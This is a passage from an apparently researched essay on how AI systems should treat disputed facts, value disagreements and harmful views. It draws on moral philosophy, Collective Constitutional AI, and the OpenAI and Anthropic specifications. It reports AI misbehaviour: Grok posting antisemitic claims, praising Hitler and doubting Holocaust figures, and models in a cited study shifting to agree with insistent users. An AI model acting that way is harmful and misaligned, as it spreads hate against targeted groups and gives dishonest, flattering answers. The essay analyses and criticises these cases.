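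The answer also shouldn't depend on who is asking. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) lists 251 disputed territories and asks models about each one in the languages of the countries that claim it, which would reveal a model that gives each side the answer it prefers. A developer can encourage such partiality by accident. The instructions for some of the training data for *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, call for balance in geopolitical disputes and also for fair representation of "the country's" claims. These two requirements could conflict if the data presents only one country's case.

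Sometimes one of the rival answers is a mistake. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions to which reliable sources give conflicting answers. The best model gave both answers 52.4% of the time and otherwise usually gave only one. One question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. Biographers generally say that she was born on the 26th and baptized on the 27th. A model that gave only the 26th would get a lower mark than one that listed both dates without comment, so the test could reward false balance. The most useful answer would give the 26th and explain where the other date comes from.

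(Reasoning before answering improved the results on this test, whereas it mostly made them worse on Fane and Surdeanu's. Perhaps remembering a second date is a different skill from recognising that a question is in dispute.)

Acknowledging a dispute is part of an accurate answer when the authorities' positions partly determine what is true, as with recognition of a state, or when the evidence is inconclusive. It becomes false balance when the fact doesn't depend on those positions and the evidence is strong. If a government denies a well-documented massacre, a system can mention the denial, but it should also say that the evidence contradicts it.

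### Is proportionality right for pure value questions?

Suppose the residents accept the same traffic forecast, agree on what their words mean, and disagree only about whether a quieter centre is worth losing the meadow. Whether a system should then represent their views in proportion to how many residents hold them depends partly on whether moral claims can be true or false.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards this view and 26% towards the opposite one. If realists are right, popularity is at most evidence on moral questions, as it is on factual ones, and the earlier accuracy calculation applies. Suppose the best arguments make a moral claim 80% likely to be true, but only 30% of people accept it. A proportional model, which affirms the claim 30% of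 the time and denies it 70% of the time, has a 38% chance of giving the right answer.

Realists also can't rely on Condorcet's theorem to show that the majority is trustworthy. The theorem assumes that people's errors are independent, but people often get their moral views from the same religion or upbringing, and for much of history most people in many societies accepted slavery. Nobody has an agreed way to arrive at a figure like 80%, because there is no record of correct answers to check anyone against, as the earlier discussion of moral expertise showed. A realist should therefore want a system to explain the arguments and be open about its uncertainty, and has little reason to want it to announce its own moral conclusions.

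Anti-realists think there are no such moral truths. If they are right, a model that takes each side of the meadow question in turn can't be inaccurate, so the main objection to proportional sampling no longer applies. But the case for proportionality still needs the claim that people are entitled to have their values count equally, because a model that tossed a coin or always expressed its developer's values couldn't be inaccurate either.

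That argument appeals to fairness between people, and it can persuade realists too. It is also a moral claim, so an anti-realist can't say that developers who reject it have missed a truth. Anti-realists can still be strongly committed to equality and criticise those developers as unfair, as they can criticise anyone whose values they oppose.

Relativists think that moral claims are true or false relative to a society's norms. If the norms of the town are what most residents accept, then the majority's view is true there and the minority's is false. An accurate model would give the majority's answer every time, so relativism doesn't support proportional sampling either.

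Fairness can also require different things of a town's decision and a chatbot's answer. The town will either build the road or not, and everyone must live with the result, so residents have a good claim to equal influence over the decision. A resident who asks a chatbot about the meadow isn't deciding for anyone else. If 30% of residents would keep the meadow, a proportional model takes their side in 30% of conversations, and the other 70% of users never hear their case. Letting everyone hear the minority's best arguments would arguably be fairer to it, even if each answer gave those arguments less space.

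Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that combining people's values, proportionally or otherwise, isn't enough for a system that talks to individuals. They think the bigger problem is that AI assistants tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. Proportionality doesn't necessarily prevent this. If the people who asked about the meadow were a representative sample of the town and the model agreed with each of them, its answers would match the spread of opinion in the town, but it would give none of them an argument against their own view.

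## When should a harmful position get less than its share?

Under the fairness argument for proportionality, everyone's values have an equal claim to be heard, but some people would deny that claim to others. Suppose 30% of a district's residents think members of a small religious minority should lose the vote. This is a harmful position, meaning a call to injure people or deny them basic rights, and not merely an offensive one. A proportional model would sometimes take this position, even in conversations with members of the minority.

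### Four things a system can do with a view

An AI system can give a view its share in several ways, and some are much easier to justify than others.

| Act | What the system might write |
|---|---|
| Reporting that the view exists | "In a recent survey, 30% of residents said the minority should lose the vote." |
| Explaining the reasons for it | An account of why supporters hold the view, with corrections where they have their facts wrong |
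| Arguing for it on request | A speech against the minority's voting rights, for a user who asked for one |
| Asserting it unprompted | "They shouldn't be voting anyway," in reply to a question about when the polls close |

The case for restriction gets stronger down this table. A survey result is a fact, and the people the view threatens need it most. Lawyers who defend the minority's rights can't prepare for a campaign they have never heard of. The right figure to report is 30%, even if a lower one would be more comfortable.

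Explaining the view is riskier, because a sympathetic account of a grievance can lead readers to share it. But historians, teachers and people who hope to change a neighbour's mind need such explanations. The system can attribute the reasons to the view's supporters and point out what is wrong with those reasons.

When an AI system argues for a position on request, it creates new persuasive material. A novelist may need a speech for a demagogue, while a campaigner may want 5,000 versions of the same speech to post under false names. The system often can't tell which of them is asking, but it could reasonably write one speech and refuse to write 5,000.

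There is almost no reason for a model to assert, unprompted, that members of a minority shouldn't vote. Someone who asks when the polls close gains nothing from hearing this view, and a member of that minority is insulted instead of helped. Yet distributional pluralism requires the model to assert the view in its own answers whenever a question calls for an opinion on the matter.

This order reflects how strong the reasons are for declining in a single conversation, not the total damage, since a speech that a user posts widely could do more harm than one stray remark.

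### Leaving malice out of the sum

Utilitarians, who judge choices by the total welfare they produce, have long argued about whether hostile wishes should count. Suppose one person's public humiliation gives 1,000 people 0.01 units of pleasure each and lowers the victim's welfare by 8 units. Total welfare rises by 1,000 × 0.01 − 8 = 2 units, so the humiliation seems to make the world better.

The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, avoided this conclusion in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982). He would exclude "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the sum, which leaves −8. He argues that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help them hurt another. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the malicious part of their personality has no claim to be counted.

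Giving malicious pleasure less weight wouldn't be enough, because if it has any weight at all, a large enough crowd can outweigh the victim. At half weight, the spectators' pleasure adds up to 5 and the total is −3, but a crowd of 2,000 would bring the total back to +2.

Other utilitarians would count everything, including sadistic pleasure. J. J. C. Smart thought that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that we object to sadism because sadists usually do harm. R. M. Hare argued that cases in which cruelty maximises welfare are too fanciful to test a moral theory. But the spectators in the example don't need strong feelings if there are enough of them. The total turns positive above 800 spectators, and a humiliating video can easily reach more people than that.

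Heath (1988) objects that putting Harsanyi's theory into practice would probably violate one of its own basic principles and threaten individual liberty. Harsanyi holds that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for that person, which is in tension with excluding some of them. He could reply that we can exclude a sadist's wish while accepting that the sadist would enjoy seeing it come true, because that enjoyment is not a reason to hurt someone.

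Harsanyi's list is harder to defend because it includes resentment. A tenant can reasonably resent a landlord who ignores a leaking roof, and excluding that complaint would favour the landlord. Harsanyi admits he has no formal test for which interests are legitimate, and says a satisfactory theory of this would be a major step forward.

Harsanyi also removes some preferences earlier, because he thinks only people's "true" preferences should count. These are the preferences they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. Some of the 30% may want to take away the minority's vote because they have heard a false rumour that it stuffs ballot boxes. That wish would disappear once they learned the truth, so Harsanyi needs to call a preference antisocial only if people would still hold it after such corrections.

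### Preferences about other people's lives

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a utilitarian should count people's personal preferences but not their external ones. A personal preference is about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, while an external preference is about what other people should get.

Suppose 100 residents vote on how to use an empty hall. Forty belong to a minority and want a prayer room, and 30 want a gym. The other 30 wouldn't use either, but they vote for the gym because they dislike the minority. The gym wins by 60 to 40, although the prayer room would win by 40 to 30 if the only votes counted were from people who wanted to use the hall. Dworkin called this double counting, because the minority loses partly to people who have no use for the hall.

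H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody is counted twice in such a case. Each of the 30 hostile residents has one vote, and Dworkin would not count it, which hardly seems like equal respect.

In a later essay, Dworkin gave a better reason: a theory that counts everyone's preferences equally can't consistently give weight to the preference that some people should count for less. Likewise, if viewpoint proportionality rests on everyone's equal claim to representation, its defenders can refuse a share to the position that a minority should lose the vote, because that position contradicts the equal claim. Their own principle gives them a reason for the exception, though logic doesn't strictly require it, since a procedure can count votes against itself, as when a club votes to dissolve.

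Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences is too broad to serve as a test for harmful positions. If ten of the 30 residents had voted for the prayer room out of kindness, he would have discarded their votes as well. Most moral and political opinions are about how other people should live or what they should get, so an AI system that excluded external preferences would have few moral or political opinions left to represent.

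*Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010; first published in 1986) starts from a similar problem. If only the amount of welfare matters, a starving person's meal and a sadist's entertainment can look equally valuable. Goodin proposes filtering, or "laundering", preferences before adding them up. He thought public debate does some of this by itself, because people who have to justify their choices to others look for reasons that others could accept.

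People can change the reasons they give without changing their motives. The 30 hostile residents could say that a prayer room would cause parking problems. A system that filtered out only openly hostile statements would then give these residents their full share. A system that tried to detect hidden motives would wrongly accuse some residents who really were worried about parking.

### Unreasonable doctrines

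John Rawls focused on the terms on which people are willing to live together, so he had less need to guess at their motives. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he describes reasonable citizens as willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do. They also accept that honest, intelligent people will disagree about religion and morality. In his view, a doctrine that would deny some citizens their basic liberties is unreasonable, and society doesn't have to make its constitution acceptable to the doctrine's followers.

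But followers of an unreasonable doctrine don't lose their rights. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a tolerant society should restrict an intolerant group's liberty only when it has good reason to believe that the group endangers its security or free institutions. For an AI system, this would mean that it shouldn't side with people who want to disenfranchise the minority, but could still report and explain their views.

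Critics reply that "unreasonable" can easily come to mean "not liberal enough". Rawls himself provided an example in a footnote in *Political Liberalism*, where he wrote that any doctrine is to that extent unreasonable if it denies women a qualified right to abortion in the first three months of pregnancy. He later explained that this was his opinion, not an argument. A developer writing rules for a chatbot could slip, as Rawls did, from defining unreasonable doctrines to condemning one side of an open question.

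### Mill's case for hearing wrong opinions

John Stuart Mill would have distrusted all these filters. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people who silence an opinion assume they can't be mistaken. The opinion might be true, or partly true. Even if it is completely false, people who never have to answer it will hold the truth as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it. Mill also wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, because people who reject an argument tend to present a weaker version of it.

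This is a good argument against a system that refuses to explain harmful views or state the arguments for them. A resident who has only read that the minority deserves the vote may not know how to answer a neighbour who claims that its members take orders from a foreign priest.

But Mill's argument doesn't support asserting such views in proportion to their popularity. The benefits he describes come from a clash of opinions, which a user doesn't hear when given one view with no reply. Mill also thought the setting matters. He wrote that someone should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but may deserve punishment for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

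He says less about who bears the burden of such debates. When residents debate whether the minority should vote, most of them risk nothing and may come to understand democracy better. But members of the minority have to defend their own citizenship repeatedly, and some may stop taking part. The debate would then lose the people who know most about the harm.

A developer might add that Mill was writing about legal punishment and social pressure, and that users can still write a speech themselves if a chatbot declines to. This argument holds as long as people have other ways to find and express opinions, but it is less convincing if a few companies' systems do much of a society's searching and writing.

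### False claims and harmful values

Holocaust denial is both harmful and false. Nazi Germany and its allies murdered about six million Jews, and the evidence includes the perpetrators' own records, population figures, physical remains and the testimony of thousands of witnesses. Accuracy is therefore enough reason for an AI system not to deny the Holocaust, without any theory of harm and however many people believe the denial.

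In 2000, the writer David Irving lost a libel case in London against the historian Deborah Lipstadt, who had called him a Holocaust denier. The judge found that Irving had deliberately misrepresented historical evidence. Mill could have cited this case, because answering Irving led historians to produce an unusually detailed public refutation. Lipstadt still refuses to debate deniers, because a debate would make denial look like one of two schools of thought. Both positions make sense for an AI system, which can explain and refute the deniers' claims without presenting denial as one side of a debate.

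Holocaust denial can also take the form of doubt. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok said that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed and that numbers can be manipulated for political purposes (Czopek, 2025, *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Grok also said that the scale of the tragedy was undeniable, but the answer was still unbalanced because it cast doubt on a well-documented figure.

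Evidence can refute the rumour about ballot boxes, but not the claim that a minority should lose the vote. Some residents may want to take away the minority's vote even after the system corrects the rumour. If a developer has the system decline to argue their case, the reason is moral, and the system should say so instead of presenting its refusal as a correction of fact.

The opposite mistake is to treat a claim as false because people use it to do harm. Suppose official statistics correctly show that the minority has a higher rate of criminal convictions, and campaigners against it quote the figure constantly. If a user asks whether the figure is right, the system should confirm it and include whatever research shows about the reasons, such as age, poverty or policing. Users who were told the figure was false and later found that it was correct would have good reason to distrust the system's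 other answers about the minority.

Harm can still affect how much evidence a claim needs, as in Rudner's argument about the toxic drug. If someone accuses the minority of poisoning a reservoir, the system should require very strong evidence before stating this as fact, because being wrong could lead to violence.

### When most people hold the harmful view

Proportional representation gives a harmful view its largest share when the people it harms have the fewest allies. In 1958, Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriages between black and white people, and many states still banned them. A proportional model at that time would have condemned such marriages in nearly every conversation. Approval didn't reach a majority until the 1990s, and by 2021 it was 94%.

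In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) makes the same point about discriminatory policies in general, arguing that popular support doesn't make them just. He adds that people may accuse a model of failing to represent human values because it resists a common prejudice.

In one sense, this accusation would be correct. A model in 1958 that never condemned interracial marriage wouldn't have represented American opinion, and its developer shouldn't have claimed that it did. But the model could have reported the Gallup figure accurately to anyone who asked. Estlund's question "What makes you boss?" is a weaker objection here than it would be against a developer who tried to change the marriage laws, because a model that doesn't repeat a prejudice doesn't take away anyone's vote.

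### Who gets called harmful

Letting developers overrule a majority also creates a danger for minorities, because powerful people have often described minorities' views as harmful. In the 1830s, several Southern US states made it a crime to circulate antislavery pamphlets, claiming that the pamphlets would incite slaves to revolt. In 1988, the British Parliament banned local councils from "promoting" homosexuality, which supporters of the ban said would protect children. An AI system that took its idea of harm from the authorities of the time would have restricted the arguments of abolitionists and gay people.

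Abolitionism wasn't harmful under the narrow definition used here, because abolitionists wanted to give people basic rights, not deny them. Critics of abolitionist pamphlets would have answered that the pamphlets could cause a slave revolt that would injure people, but that was a prediction about how others would react, and most of the pamphlets didn't call for violence.

Even a narrow definition leaves difficult cases. Opponents of abortion think it denies a child the right to life, and its defenders think a ban denies women control over their own bodies. If a system accepted both descriptions, it would have to treat both sides as harmful. The death penalty also injures people, yet few developers would want a model to treat its supporters like people who call for a massacre. So the definition works best when there is little serious dispute about who has the right in question, and when the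 position isn't about lawful punishment or self-defence. Someone has to judge whether each condition is met, and could abuse that judgment.

One safeguard is to change the group and check whether the system's answer changes. Neuman similarly asks whether a model's decisions would still be defensible if the groups' identities and relative numbers were different. If a system refuses to write a speech against Muslims' voting rights, it should also refuse to write one against Christians'. This test exposes favouritism but not every bad rule. A ban on all religious persuasion would pass, even though it would be much harder on a new religion looking for converts than on an established one.

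Asking the public what is harmful doesn't solve the problem either. Ali and colleagues found that raters disagree widely about which texts are toxic.

### The window of reasonableness

With the simplest version of the "window of reasonableness" that Sorensen and colleagues suggest, a proportional model would drop every unreasonable answer and share out the rest in the original proportions. If $W$ is the set of reasonable answers, the model gives each answer $y$ in $W$ with probability

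$$P_M(y \mid x) = \frac{P_G(y \mid x)}{\sum_{z \in W} P_G(z \mid x)}$$

and never gives the others. Suppose 50% of residents think the minority should keep the vote, 30% think it should lose it and 20% are undecided. With the 30% outside the window, the model supports the minority's vote 50/70 = 71% of the time and is undecided 29% of the time.

The total variation distance between the model and the population is then 0.30, the same as the share of the excluded view. If 60% of residents wanted to disenfranchise the minority, the distance would be 0.60, and few people would call the model proportional. The window therefore causes the largest departures from proportionality where prejudice is most common.

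Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, an answer falls within the window if it is popular enough. A view that 30% of residents hold would probably qualify, but a harmless belief that only 2% hold, such as that nobody should work on Saturdays, might not.

The definition avoids this only because it also allows "top-down restrictions", for example for safety. When a harmful view is popular, these restrictions are almost the only thing that reduces its share, and they come from the developer rather than the poll. They could take the form of a fixed floor of the kind Kazeev and Phan propose. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with steerable models. They say developers may want to stop users from steering a model towards hate speech, but that the choice of what to allow can be subjective or arbitrary.

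### Hateful statements in a public vote

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had to make such choices when they asked the public to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where participants propose statements and vote on one another's. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles, and used it to train a model.

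Before that, moderators removed hateful or offensive statements, along with duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, leaving only 275. The totals don't show how many of the removed statements were hateful. Where they could, the moderators rewrote statements instead of deleting them. For example, they changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

This was an input filter like Goodin's, and the Collective Intelligence Project operated it alone, using criteria that it and Anthropic had chosen in advance. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the exercise, admits that some decisions were subjective and that reasonable people could disagree with them. One rejected statement said that people with criminal records should have restricted access to AI. It's easy to see why someone might call this discriminatory, but a participant might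 have meant it as a safety rule. (Anthropic doesn't say which criterion it failed.)

After moderation, the researchers chose statements by a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. A statement's score is the product of the estimated probabilities that a member of each group agrees with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

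Here $s$ is the statement and $g$ runs over the groups. With two groups, a statement supported by 60% of each scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while one supported by 90% of one group and 30% of the other scores 0.27. If the groups were the same size, an ordinary poll would show 60% support for both statements. The cut-off for the constitution was about 0.723, so a statement needed support from roughly 85% of each group, or more from one to make up for less from the other.

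Huang and colleagues say that multiplying the scores helps protect against the tyranny of the majority. It does protect a large group with distinctive opinions, but a small minority may not form a group of its own. Suppose each group has 500 members, and 30 people in one of them belong to a persecuted minority. If everyone except those 30 supported a rule that harmed them, the rule would score 0.94 × 1 = 0.94, easily enough to enter the constitution, so the minority would have to rely mainly on the moderators for protection. The survey company also couldn't balance the sample by race, so the exercise couldn't guarantee racial minorities their usual share of votes.

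The participants seem to have wanted limits too. The first principle in the constitution that Anthropic (2023) published is to choose the response that is "the least dangerous or hateful". Another is to give balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation. They conflict if reflecting a side means arguing for it, but much less if it means reporting that the side exists and explaining its reasons.

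The model trained on the public's constitution also showed less stereotyping than one trained on Anthropic's own, on all nine social dimensions the researchers tested. So public input doesn't have to make a model more prejudiced. But this input had passed through the moderators and the consensus measure, and the result might have been different without them.

### Grok and the company it kept

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages on X. According to Czopek, they followed a post in which a troll account with a Jewish-sounding name called children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and it later described his methods, including camps, as effective. It also called itself "MechaHitler". Grok made these claims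 in its own voice, although leading questions from users prompted some of them.

xAI apologised and said that "deprecated code" had made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. The longer statement in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) says that the code came from an update late on 7 July and was active for 16 hours. It also says that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

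The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced xAI's technical explanation. After experiments that included removing parts of Grok's instructions, the company blamed three passages: one to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct; one to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply; and one to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these instructions made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. Musk similarly said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

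This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. None of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler, so that material must have come from the thread or from the model's training. Experts Czopek interviewed thought Grok's training on posts from X probably played a part. xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

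Grok also failed in this way in May, around the time it questioned the Holocaust figures, when it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In one reply, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and described both sides, without mentioning the baseball player whose pay the user had asked about. The reply didn't take a side, but its account of the dispute was irrelevant and made an unfounded claim look like a serious possibility.

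The instruction to reflect the tone and context of a post nearly makes each thread its own reference population. Suppose 1% of X's users hold an extremist view, but they write 60% of the posts in a particular thread. A model that matched all users would express the view in 1% of its answers, and one that matched the thread would express it in 60%. Extremists could then choose the model's reference population by posting in a thread together, and a window of reasonableness based on that thread's opinions would include their view.

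## How do developers and researchers propose to apply these distinctions?

Users often ask about facts, values and rights in a single question, so developers need rules that cover all three together. Researchers have proposed several approaches, and two leading developers have published the rules they want their models to follow.

### Accuracy, honesty and law as constraints

Kazeev and Phan borrow the structure of their proposal from constrained optimisation, the branch of mathematics that looks for the best option among those that meet certain conditions. A model should maximise competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, and the conditions are factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. If $C(y)$ stands for how well an answer $y$ solves the problem, the proposal amounts to

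$$\max_{y} \; C(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \in \text{Accurate} \cap \text{Honest} \cap \text{Lawful}$$

An answer that breaks a condition is excluded, so the model can't make up for a lie by being very helpful, as it could if it maximised a weighted sum of the four. When no helpful answer meets all the conditions, the model can still refuse.

This matters most when a lie would do some good. Patients who overestimate a treatment may take it more regularly, so a model trained only on health outcomes could learn to exaggerate the treatment's benefits. Kazeev and Phan rule out both this kind of exaggeration and flattery. They would let a model choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor would, but not make things up. They are more permissive when a user asks for persuasive writing, so a model could draft a sales pitch, but it still couldn't fabricate a customer's testimonial.

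Law and honesty can also conflict. The European "right to be forgotten" requires search engines to leave out some true information about people. Kazeev and Phan propose that developers comply as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission where the law allows. If a government insists that a model assert something false, no answer can be both legal and honest, and the developer has to obey or leave the market.

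Above this floor, they allow pluralism in two areas. The first is presentation, such as language, formality and which country's law the model assumes a question is about. The second is legitimate value tradeoffs, such as economic growth against conservation, for which they recommend Overton pluralism. A tradeoff is legitimate if no external benchmark shows that one side is right and a model can express either side without falling below the floor.

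The dispute over the meadow passes this test, but so do some harmful positions. "Women should not hold public office" is a value claim, and a model could argue for it without stating a falsehood or helping anyone break a law. Kazeev and Phan say that values about gender roles have no external benchmark, yet they object to a model that reproduces a population's misogyny. They say safety limits on lawful but harmful answers should remain, but those limits are not part of the floor. So their proposal handles false claims well but needs a separate rule for harmful positions.

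They also ask four audiences to commit to something:

- Machine learning researchers should train models on outcomes instead of approval, for example by judging a business plan by how the business does and not by whether the user liked the plan.
- Alignment teams should train for the floor first and add cultural adaptation afterwards. They should check that local versions stay above the floor, and publish each version of it with reasons, so that outsiders can challenge it.
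- Policymakers should encourage adaptation of language and style but resist it on matters of substance. This is hard to square with the view that a model's recommendations can vary across legitimate tradeoffs.
- Everyone should try to make AI "a better version of ourselves", which is too vague to test.

### Who chose the floor?

One objection to a floor is that it reflects only the views of whoever writes it, whereas polls and votes give everyone a say. Kazeev and Phan reply that a fair procedure can still produce a bad result, and that majorities have often supported exclusion and discrimination. They add that current training is hardly democratic, since "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever raters a company's budget covered.

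Their reply works for factual accuracy, because whether DNA in food is dangerous doesn't depend on how many people think it is. It works less well for the boundary between the floor and legitimate tradeoffs. They cite an estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly, and they count this among the views that a model shouldn't endorse. Research can show how much such punishment harms children, but placing the view on one side of the boundary also requires a value judgment about how much authority parents should have. Estlund's question about what makes the expert the boss has some force here, because a company is deciding which of its users' values count as legitimate.

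The point about raters compares the floor with a poor form of democracy. A company can consult the public more openly, as Huang and colleagues showed with an exercise in which about 1,000 people voted on rules for a chatbot. A developer could use such a process to help decide which tradeoffs are legitimate, but not to settle facts. Kazeev and Phan might accept this, since they say they support open public processes.

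Another objection is that accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness are themselves the values of one culture, the post-Enlightenment West. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of the floor comes from some tradition. But they argue that these four differ from other values because each is judged against something other than a population's preferences: accuracy against the world, competence against results, honesty against the model's own probabilities, and lawfulness against how predictably rules apply.

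This is convincing for accuracy, since a vaccine that prevents measles in Oslo also prevents it in Lagos. It is less convincing for competence, because nobody can measure results without first choosing a goal. Kazeev and Phan note that educational advice could aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they let the user's goal decide. But a parent who wants to steer a child into the family business may not share the child's goal.

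Honesty also involves some cultural choices. Their definition of honesty forbids "strategically incomplete" answers, while some families expect a doctor to keep a fatal diagnosis from the patient. The objection is therefore partly right about honesty and competence, but it gives no reason to let popular opinion decide the answers to factual questions.

### Separate labels for support and certainty

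Sorensen and colleagues propose listing the reasonable answers with the "support or certainty" of each, which would let a developer avoid a strict cut-off between settled and open questions. Support and certainty can differ widely, so each needs its own label. A support label would show how many people hold a view, in which population and when, and a certainty label would show how much credence the evidence justifies.

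The certainty label usually doesn't measure anything on a value question. Saying "with 60% certainty" that a quieter town centre is worth losing the meadow would suggest that someone had worked this out. A model could instead give the support figure without a certainty label and describe the main arguments.

A model needs to split a mixed answer into separate claims before labeling it. For example, 49% of people might support building a bypass, while the forecast that it will cut traffic has a credence of 80%. If the model attached the 80% to "build the bypass", it would present a traffic forecast as a verdict on the whole project.

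The labels let users see why a model's answer casts doubt on a popular claim. However, for most questions nobody has run a survey, and a made-up support figure would be worse than none. Koehler's results suggest that percentages alone don't prevent false balance, so the answer would still need to state plainly which side the evidence supports. Support figures might also pressure people in a minority to change their values, which is a reason to leave the figures out unless the user wants to know what others think.

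### Keeping disagreement visible

Proportions and labels describe what a model should put in an answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues are more interested in what happens after the user replies. They want assistants to do three things when a conversation turns to contested values:

- **Scoping** means making clear that a view, whether the user's or the model's, is one of several.
- **Signalling** means pointing out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with the evidence.
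- **Repair** means changing position because of a new argument or new evidence, and not because the user insists.

Suppose a user says that the meadow is worthless. The model mentions the people who walk there, the user repeats the claim more angrily, and the model agrees. Each answer might look acceptable by itself, but the problem is the change between them. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that training on ratings of single answers makes this problem worse, because an annoyed user tends to prefer answers in which the model gives in.

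The proposed "Pluralistic Repair Score" is meant to distinguish changes a model makes for good reasons from changes it makes under pressure. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both models shifted considerably towards the user's view, and the quality of their repairs was low. The paper presents the test only as an illustration, with samples of 198 and 100, and newer models have since replaced both. The paper also acknowledges that someone must judge which changes are "principled". If a model changes its answer after a user quotes scripture, a religious grader might consider the quotation a good reason, while a secular grader might consider it pressure.

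This proposal still needs a rule for deciding which views are reasonable. If a user insists that the Earth is flat, the model should point to the evidence, because presenting the matter as a conflict of perspectives would create false balance. The proposal works best among views that meet a minimum standard like Kazeev and Phan's, where it stops a model from agreeing with everyone in turn.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

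OpenAI (2025) sorts questions by type in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under the version of 27 October 2025, a model should answer a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, by emphasising the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.

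The exception is fundamental violations of human rights. A model should clearly state that genocide and slavery are wrong. This rule doesn't depend on public opinion, so it would apply even in a society where most people approved of slavery.

Under OpenAI's instructions for topics with several perspectives, a model should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". This allocates space by two measures, which can conflict. For example, recent divine creation is widely accepted in the United States but has almost no evidential support. The rule for factual questions implies that evidence should take priority in that case. On a pure value question, there may be no evidence to weigh, so space would depend on acceptance, and a view that 2% of people hold would get very little, however good its arguments are. OpenAI also doesn't specify whose acceptance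 counts, which leaves the problem of choosing a reference population.

In a different section, OpenAI says a model should generally argue for any position on the spectrum of opinion when a user asks, such as that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. When a user requests an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the model in the approved reply first notes that his regime caused millions of deaths. OpenAI also treats refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "a form of agenda", although its restrictions on harmful content still apply.

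Objectivity is the default, but users and developers can change it. A developer who builds an app on an OpenAI model can have it answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI admits that the app's users may not know this. OpenAI is stricter about its own product, ChatGPT, where customisation by third parties must not introduce biases that keep users from forming informed opinions.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains this restraint by saying that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The rule on slavery shows that OpenAI accepts some adjudication, but only where few people would object. OpenAI has also run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which led to some changes in an earlier version of the Spec, though it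 concedes that the studies don't yet reflect broad perspectives.

OpenAI updated the Spec on 18 August 2026. According to the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the changes clarify how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for false balance because a user who asks why doctors hide the dangers of a safe drug has already assumed that the drug is dangerous and that doctors are hiding it.

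### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies more on judgment and less on rules for each type of question. Under the version online in June 2026, Claude should by default try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". It should make the best case for most viewpoints if someone asks, and keep its opinions on issues like abortion to itself. Anthropic worries that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its views could make people think more alike.

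The word "consensus" doesn't specify whose agreement matters, but an empirical consensus should presumably mean agreement among people who know the evidence. If it meant agreement among the public, Claude would have to treat evolution as an open question in the United States. Anthropic also asks that Claude's confidence follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies.

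Official positions aren't always reliable. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. Large studies had found no link, including a Danish study of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in more than 650,000 children. A model that simply repeated the agency's position would have become less accurate. But a model that contradicts an official body could be wrong, and few users could tell. It should therefore also report the official position and explain why its own answer differs.

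A moral consensus can also be mistaken. If a model in 1958 had been required to present several perspectives only where there was no consensus, it could have left out the views of the few Americans who approved of interracial marriage. Anthropic partly guards against this by telling Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry.

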